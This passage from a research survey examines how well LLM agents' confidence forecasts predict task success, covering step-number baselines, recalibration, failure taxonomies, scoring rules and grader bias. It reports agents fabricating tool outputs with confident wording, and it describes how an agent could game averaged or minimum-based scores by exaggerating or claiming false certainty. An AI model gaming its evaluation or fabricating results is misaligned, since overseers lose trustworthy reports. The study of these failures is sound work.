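| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 / 0.300 / 0.533 | 0.008 / 0.196 / 0.549 | 0.021 / 0.168 / 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 / 0.595 / 0.293 | below 0.001 / 0.098 / 0.498 | 0.009 / 0.089 / 0.768 |

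On ALFWorld, the stated forecast did worse than the step number on all three measures for both models, and all the differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after the correction. Gemini's stated forecast ranked runs clearly better, and that difference remained significant, although the forecast's checkpoint ECE was more than 0.2 worse. Gemini's runs were so short and so similar in length that the step number had an AUROC of 0.495.

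The step number's high AUROC on ALFWorld exaggerates its usefulness. Suppose every successful run lasts 18 steps and every failed run lasts 50. A random checkpoint from a successful run will then usually have a lower step number than one from a failed run, so ranking checkpoints by step number gives an AUROC of 0.82. But during the first 18 steps, the step number can't distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, because all runs at the same step get the same forecast.

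In the separate ALFWorld test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the step number predicted failure better than stated confidence over all steps, with an AUROC of 0.817 compared with 0.740. In the first three steps, when stopping a run that will fail would save the most, stated confidence did better, scoring 0.689 compared with 0.499 for the step number.

The same caution applies to Llama's AUROC of 0.293. Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor relying on Llama's forecasts would do worse than one that ignored them, which is right if the monitor applies the same threshold at every step. But a forecast that rose with each step, whatever was happening in the run, would have had an AUROC of about 0.23. The result therefore doesn't establish that, at the same step, Llama was more confident in failing runs than in successful ones.

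The step number also partly reflects how hard the task is. Runs on the easiest type of ALFWorld task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones for every coding agent it examined. But when it compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. A long run may therefore indicate a difficult task more than an agent that has gone wrong.

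*Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a family of web-browsing agents, reports that very short runs also tended to fail, because the agent answered too soon. The success rate peaked after a small number of steps and then declined steadily. A forecast based on step number would have to be refitted for each kind of task.

### Recalibration can remove the error and the information

Isotonic regression reduced Llama's checkpoint ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001. Llama's success rate tended to fall as its forecasts rose, and isotonic regression can only fit a non-decreasing curve, so the best fit was a flat line. Every forecast became 0.110, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. The recalibrated Brier score of 0.098 is what that constant forecast would get, since $0.110\times0.890=0.098$. The AUROC rose from 0.293 to 0.498 only because recalibration had erased the order of the forecasts.

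The constant forecast of 0.110 isn't even calibrated at most steps. Llama completed 31.7% of its runs, so at the first step the forecast is too low by about 0.21. This is because each failed run supplied 50 checkpoints and each successful run only about 13. A user who relied on the forecast to decide whether to start a task would be much too pessimistic.

Recalibrating the HotpotQA forecasts had a similar weakness. It reduced the checkpoint ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 by correcting the first three steps, which supplied about 90% of the checkpoints. The gap grew at steps 5 and 6. A separate map for each step might fix this, but only 15 runs reached step 6, far too few to fit one.

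Recalibration at least needs few labelled runs. On HotpotQA, recalibrating with 25 labelled runs improved on the calibration of the stated forecast in about three quarters of resamples, and using 200 almost always did, but more labels did not improve the ranking.

Training the agent itself can help somewhat more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewarded each forecast based on the run's final outcome. On ALFWorld, this reduced the ECE from 0.419 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of that reduction came from the agent learning how rarely runs succeed, since its mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. But the AUROC in the first three steps also rose, from 0.689 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The trained agent was better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not clearly better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

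An estimator fitted to an agent's runs can also go out of date when the agent's developer trains it further. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) fitted several estimators to a base model and applied them to the same model after reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.675 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration and from 0.745 to 0.491 for another estimator, CCPS. Two estimators that relied less on the details of the run held up.

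Better ranking usually requires a signal other than the model's stated confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, an estimator that read the model's internal activations had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and environment. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that activations predicted failure earlier than features of the agent's behaviour did. People who can access the model only through a commercial interface can't use either method.

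### Too little confidence in steps, and too much at the first mistake

The ALFWorld agents made the opposite error about their individual actions. Both models underestimated the probability that their current action was correct at all 50 steps. The gap widened from −0.225 in the first ten steps to −0.311 in the last ten for Qwen, and from −0.107 to −0.133 for Llama. Late in a run, the agents therefore had too little confidence in the next action and far too much in the final result. Lowering both estimates by the same amount would improve the estimate for the final result but make the one for the next action worse.

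The lenient step labels explain some of this. About 96% of actions were labeled correct, including many that brought the agent no closer to its goal, and an agent that is making no progress has good reason to doubt its actions.

The models' confidence in their actions did not drop when they made their first mistake. That mistake came on average 35% of the way through the run for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and mean confidence in the mistaken action was 0.856 for Qwen and 0.844 for Llama. The published gaps and success rates imply that average confidence over the first ten steps was about 0.74 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama.

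Llama and Qwen each recovered from mistakes in roughly six of ten runs, but only 8% of Llama's runs with a mistake succeeded, and 10% of Qwen's. Lin and colleagues attribute these low success rates to the steps spent on repairs. When the first mistake came early, only 6% of Llama's runs and 3% of Qwen's succeeded.

Lost steps alone can't explain that last result, because an early mistake leaves more time for repairs. The result may come from measuring a mistake's position as a fraction of the run's length. A mistake at step 10 comes 20% of the way through a failed run of 50 steps but halfway through a successful run of 20, so mistakes in failed runs look earlier. Longer runs also offer more chances for a mistake, and hard tasks can cause both mistakes and failure. The low success rates therefore don't show how much harm the first mistake did.

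Measuring the harm requires restarting the agent before and after the mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 47 failed runs of a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. They rebuilt the state of the repository at many points in each run and let the agent continue from there, an average of 331 times per run. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point, which a forecast made there should match.

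Four OpenAI models had read the records of these runs and marked the first mistake in each. At 107 of the 162 marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall, and only 7 marks matched the step with the largest drop. The ALFWorld planner derives its labels from the environment's state, so they may be more reliable than labels a model assigns by reading a transcript. Shen and colleagues estimate that in the coding runs, restarting at the point chosen from their measurements would have raised the success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a marked mistake would have lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

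## How the failures are classified, and how metrics can hide them

One way to classify a failed run is by its first mistake. The restarts by Shen and colleagues showed that such a label can look precise and still identify the wrong step. Other classifications carry the same risk, because researchers sort failures by what they can observe, which isn't always what caused them.

### By source, method and stage

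Lin and colleagues sorted 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, collected up to 9 July 2026. Two people labelled each paper independently. When they disagreed, a language model proposed a label and a third person decided. The labels answer three questions:

- What causes the uncertainty? The categories are ambiguity or noise in the task, missing knowledge, tools and the environment, errors that accumulate over a run, and errors that agents pass to each other.
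- How do researchers estimate or use it? There are eight families of methods, shown as columns in the table below, and a ninth category for papers with no method of their own.
- Where in the agent's work does the method apply? The stages are the rows of the table.

One of the methods, conformal prediction, returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. A robot can act if the set contains one action and ask for help if it contains several. Each cell gives the number of papers, and a paper can count in more than one cell.

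| Stage | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | Token probability | Conformal | Bayesian or ensemble | Whole-run estimates | Abstaining or handing over | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Tool use | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Retrieval | 2 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Memory | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
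| Several agents | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Retrieval accounts for 58 of the 159 entries and tool use for only 13. Ten of the 48 combinations have no paper at all. Some of these are technically hard to study. For example, the guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that cases are interchangeable, which fails when agents influence each other. But asking an agent how confident it is in a plan takes almost no effort, so difficulty doesn't explain why no paper covers that combination. The researchers also found no paper that tests whether a small agent trained to imitate a larger one inherits its calibration over whole runs.

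A cell in the table can be empty even if someone has done the work. The search terms came from the same categories, so the search could easily miss papers that use other words. The choice of labels also affects which cells are empty. The table shows no paper on token probabilities in tool use, although Oh, Park and colleagues had tested such scores on customer-service agents in February.

Classifying failures by source helps in choosing how to respond to them, but it doesn't show whether a confidence estimate is too high, too low or badly ranked.

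### By what the agent did with its tools

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, classified the tool errors of 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks the model needed a tool, which returned a value that contradicted the one the model had probably memorized. In the other 250, the model had the same tools but should have answered directly. A rule-based program and two language models voted on how to label each response. The four errors are:

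- a skipped call, when the model needed a tool but made no valid call;
- an ignored result, when it called the tool but didn't use what came back;
- a fabricated output, when it added details that the tool hadn't returned;
- a needless call, when it used a tool for a question that required none.

The best model, Grok-4.3, used its tools correctly on 86.3% of the tasks that required them. Similar scores hid different errors. Qwen3.6-27B scored 79.3% and GPT-5.4-mini 79.1%, but Qwen skipped 19.9% of the calls and ignored 0.7% of the results, while GPT skipped 14.2% and ignored 5.5%. The rate of ignored results also varied by subject. According to Soni's poster for *ToolFailBench*, the median was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, perhaps because models tend to use a share price they remember instead of the one the tool returns.

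These labels record what the models did, not how confident they were. No model gave a probability, so its confidence can't be compared with its success rate. A model may skip a call because it is sure of the value it remembers, or because it fails to write the call in a valid format.

Whether a behaviour counts as a failure also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues altered tool results and counted it as a failure when the agent accepted them. Soni counts it as a success when the model accepts a value that contradicts its memory. The right choice depends on how reliable the tool is, and neither study measured how reliable the model thought the tool was.

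*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* sorts failures by whether the user can see them. This distinction helps in deciding where to add checks, because a user who sees an error message already knows that something went wrong. When the researchers injected faults into tools, agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and gave a confident fabrication in 6% to 26%. As in most studies of this kind, "confident" describes how the answer was worded. A second model that checked claims against the tools' output reduced the number of fabrications.

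An engineering team may find it more useful to know which component to inspect. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) groups fifteen failures under reasoning, inputs and context, and operations. Overconfidence is one of the five reasoning failures, alongside hallucination and endless loops.

### Miscalibration as a common explanation

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues took the opposite approach and proposed treating many of these failures as forms of miscalibration. They define miscalibration broadly as a mismatch between a model's output and a target it should match.

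| Form | What is compared | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution given in the prompt | Choosing 7 more than 60% of the time as a "random" number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | Being certain that "strawberry" contains two Rs |
| Distributional | The range of answers | A reference range of valid answers | Giving a Black character a stereotyped way of speaking |
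| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its ability or of an action's value | Actual success or benefit | Reasoning for a thousand tokens about 2 + 3 |

Only the semantic and metacognitive forms involve confidence in the sense of a probability of success, but the probabilistic form still matters for consistency scores. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure, but its simulated tosses don't match it. If its sampled answers misrepresent its uncertainty about facts in the same way, the share that agree will be a poor confidence estimate.

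Soni's results allow a rough test of Hu and colleagues' view that models call unnecessary tools because they are underconfident. If that view were right, a model that makes many unnecessary calls should rarely skip a necessary one. Yet Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98.4% of the tasks that needed no tool and on only 79.4% of the tasks that needed one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 77.7% and 75.8%. A habit of calling whatever tool is available explains these results better than underconfidence does, and adjusting a confidence threshold wouldn't fix it.

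Hu and colleagues call their framework diagnostic rather than causal, and don't claim that miscalibration is the only cause of these failures. The framework is a good guide to what to measure, but it gives no reason to expect that correcting one form of miscalibration would correct the others.

### Scores that don't reward the true probability

A metric can hide a failure, however the failure is classified. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey argued in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that the usual metrics don't reliably reward an agent for giving its true probability of success at each point of a run.

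The proofs are in a longer paper, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026), whose first theorem is about ECE. Suppose half the runs reach a point where the chance of success is 0.2, and the other half reach one where it is 0.8. Forecasts that match these chances have an ECE of 0, but so does a forecast of 0.5 for every run, so ECE has the same weakness here as in the ten-task example. The Brier score does separate them, at 0.16 for the matching forecasts and 0.25 for the constant one.

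The second theorem concerns the common practice of reducing a run's forecasts to one number and scoring only that. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the first step and then moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. The effect depends on how the evaluator combines the two forecasts:

- With the average, an agent that gives the true probabilities ends up with 0.6 or 0.4, for an expected Brier score of 0.22. An agent that exaggerates its second forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 gets averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and a better score of 0.21.
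- With the minimum, an agent can improve its score by claiming certainty at the first step, which leaves the second forecast as the minimum.
- With the last forecast alone, giving the true probability is the best policy at the last step, but earlier forecasts can be arbitrary without any penalty.

The proposed remedy is to score each forecast separately and add the results:

$$\mathrm{TPS}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,S(c_t,Y).$$

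Here $S$ is a score whose expected value is highest only when the forecast $c_t$ equals the true probability, such as the logarithmic score or the Brier score with its sign reversed. The weights $w_t$ are positive and fixed in advance. Forecasting the true probability maximizes the expected value of every term, so it also maximizes the expected value of the sum.

The weights in the experiments, $w_t=2(T-t+1)/(T(T+1))$, don't fully meet that condition because $T$ is the length that each run turned out to have. Suppose half the runs succeed after two steps, the rest fail after ten, and nobody can tell them apart at the first step. The first forecast has a weight of 0.67 in the successful runs and 0.18 in the failed ones, so the best-scoring forecast is $0.67/(0.67+0.18)\approx0.79$, although the true probability of success is 0.5. With these weights, the score can reward overconfidence whenever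 successful runs are shorter. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this, as does the version of the Brier score that Lin and colleagues use, which gives every checkpoint the same weight.

The main experiment used Gemma 4 31B in a ReAct harness on 201 runs of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Most of the model's stated confidences were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Recalibrating them with Platt scaling changed AUROC by only 0.010, or 0.3 standard errors, but improved the new score by 5.67 units, or 43 standard errors.

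We can learn little from the size of that improvement. The experiment used the logarithmic score, under which a failed run with a forecast of 0.95 receives a penalty of 3.0 units. Before recalibration, the forecasts scored 5.66 units worse on average than a constant forecast at the success rate. A gap that large requires forecasts even closer to 1. If a run with a forecast of exactly 1.00 fails, the penalty is infinite unless the evaluator first lowers the forecast slightly, so the result depends on that adjustment. As expected, recalibration hardly changed the AUROC. A more informative result is that the recalibrated forecasts scored only 0.008 units better than the constant forecast.

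### Runs that an evaluation leaves out

The same researchers ran the agent 500 times on WebShop, a simulated shop. It finished 163 runs, reached the step limit in 145, and produced malformed output in 192. An evaluation of only the finished runs would use about a third of the data.

Raghu and colleagues excluded the malformed runs, because bad output may be related to failure, and compared the other two groups. The runs that reached the limit were three times as long as the finished ones, but the agent's mean confidence differed by only 0.007. When the researchers included these longer runs and counted them as failures, the score for recalibrated stated confidence rose from −0.816 to −0.657. The score for one token-probability estimate fell by 2.07, because the estimate had been high on those runs. Leaving out long runs can therefore make an overconfident estimator look better than it is.

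Runs stopped at the step limit are failures if the agent has to forecast success within that limit. If it has to forecast success with unlimited time, their outcome is unknown, and someone needs to let a sample of them continue. The prompt should make clear which forecast is meant.

### Length and the grader

An estimator can also look good because it makes the same mistakes as the grader. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight confidence methods on four models and four question sets, with seven ways of grading the answers. Many graders compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, and some of these give short answers higher scores, as sequence probability does.

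Suppose 50 short and 50 long answers are each half right and half wrong. A score that prefers short answers then has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks every long answer wrong, the 25 answers it accepts are all short, while 50 of the 75 it rejects are long. The measured AUROC is

$$\tfrac{50}{75}\times1+\tfrac{25}{75}\times\tfrac12\approx0.83,$$

although the score contains no information about correctness. Random grading errors would only pull the AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any method.

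In the experiment, a baseline that used only answer length was competitive under the graders that compare words or use numerical measures of similarity, but came last under the language-model judges. The judges also agreed most closely with human labels, which four people had given to each of 450 answers. But if the same model provides both the confidence and the grade, its errors can affect both, so Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels.

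The choice of grader can change the ranking of models as well as methods. Using the rule-based program alone, Soni found correct tool use on 70.4% of tasks for Qwen3.5-9B and 68.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When all three graders voted, Claude led with 76.5% to Qwen's 70.0%.

For agents, run length is a further complication. In the HotpotQA test by Lin and colleagues, a forecast from the step number had an AUROC of 0.562, and adding the run's final length raised it to 0.645. Final length is a fair baseline for estimators that read finished runs, such as those of Bouchard and Chauhan, but not for estimators meant to warn during the run.

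### Bins and shared outcomes

ECE is usually above zero even for a perfect forecaster, because chance moves the success rate in each bin. In a bin with $n_b$ cases and a true success rate of $p$, the expected gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n_b}}.$$

With 100 cases spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.10. With five bins, it would be about 0.07. Saturated estimates fill fewer bins, so their ECE is inflated less. Comparing a saturated estimator with a varied one by ECE on a small sample can therefore be biased against the varied one.

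The problem gets worse when researchers look for the step with the largest calibration error. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the largest ECE at any step with at least 30 checkpoints was 2.3 times the overall ECE. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same number of checkpoints and found a median ratio of 2.2, so the observed ratio was not evidence of a problem at particular steps. The signed gap did show a problem at particular steps, because it revealed errors in opposite directions that pooling had hidden.

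Counting the checkpoints of one run as separate cases also makes a result look far too precise. The Qwen3.5-9B experiment on ALFWorld had about 17,000 checkpoints from 512 runs of 134 games. The standard error of a 50% success rate would be 0.4 percentage points for 17,000 independent cases, 2.2 points for 512 and 4.3 points for 134.

Lin and colleagues therefore resampled whole runs on HotpotQA and whole games on ALFWorld, and refitted the recalibration in every resample. On HotpotQA, this widened the interval for the recalibrated ECE from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133.

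### Ten fields for comparing two results

To compare two reported failures, a reader needs to know the model, how the researchers obtained the confidence estimates, the harness, the tools, the task, the checkpoint, the success rate, the metric, the kind of failure and the sample size. The metric entry should also identify the grader and the bins if either affects the result. The table gives these details for eight earlier results.

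| Study and model | Confidence | Harness | Tools | Task | Checkpoint | Success rate | Metric | Failure | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues: GPT-5.2-Codex | Stated | Separate assessor | File reading, code search | SWE-bench Pro | Finished patch | 35% | ECE 0.42, AUROC 0.58 | Overconfidence, weak discrimination | 100 tasks |
| Zhang, Choubey and colleagues: model not named | Stated | ReAct | Shop search and clicks | WebShop | Last step | 29.3% | ECE 0.335, AUROC 0.863 | Overconfidence | 140 tasks |
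| Mehta: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated | ReAct | Title search, text retrieval | HotpotQA | Final answer | 81.5% (of 200 questions) | AUROC 0.52 | Lack of discrimination | 100 questions |
| Lin and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B | Stated | ReAct | Title lookup | HotpotQA | Steps 4 to 6 | 29% of checkpoints | Signed gap +0.286 | Late overconfidence | 55 runs |
| Lin and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | Stated | ReAct | Household actions | ALFWorld | Every step | 31.7% | AUROC 0.293 | Reversed ranking | 416 runs |
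| Bouchard and Chauhan: Qwen3.5-9B | P(True) | Text actions | Function calls | BFCL-v4 | Last action | 65% | AUROC 0.75 | Reference for the next line | 200 tasks |
| Bouchard and Chauhan: Qwen3.5-9B | P(True) | Text actions | Airline database | τ²-bench airline | Last action | 74% | AUROC 0.36 | Failure to transfer | 50 tasks |
| Bouchard and Chauhan: MiniMax-M3 | P(True) | Text actions | Airline database | τ²-bench airline | Last action | 74% | ECE 0.56, AUROC 0.66 | Underconfidence | 50 tasks |

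Few of these results allow a clean comparison. The two Qwen3.5-9B results differ only in the task and its tools, so they are reasonable evidence of a failure to transfer, although the airline result is based on only 13 failed runs.

The two HotpotQA results differ in model, checkpoint and metric, so they can't show whether Claude's confidence was better than Qwen's, even though both used stated confidence in a ReAct loop. The model behind the WebShop result is unnamed, so readers can't tell whether a later result with the same harness reflects a better model.

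Filling a grid of models, harnesses and tools with the agent studies described so far would leave many cells empty:

- Harnesses that write a complete plan first have no results for confidence, with any model or tool.
- The harness that keeps an agent's doubts in memory has results for simulated homes, shops and websites, but none for code repositories or customer-service databases.
- Groups of communicating agents answered questions without tools, so all their cells for search, code and databases are empty.
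- For native tool calls in customer service, there are consistency scores for gpt-4o-mini on retail tasks, but no results for stated confidence or P(True).
- No model has used both search and code on the same questions while giving its confidence.
- No coding model has forecast the success of its own run and also assessed that run from outside at the same step.
- Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have accepted or rejected finished code, but have no results for stated probabilities in any harness.
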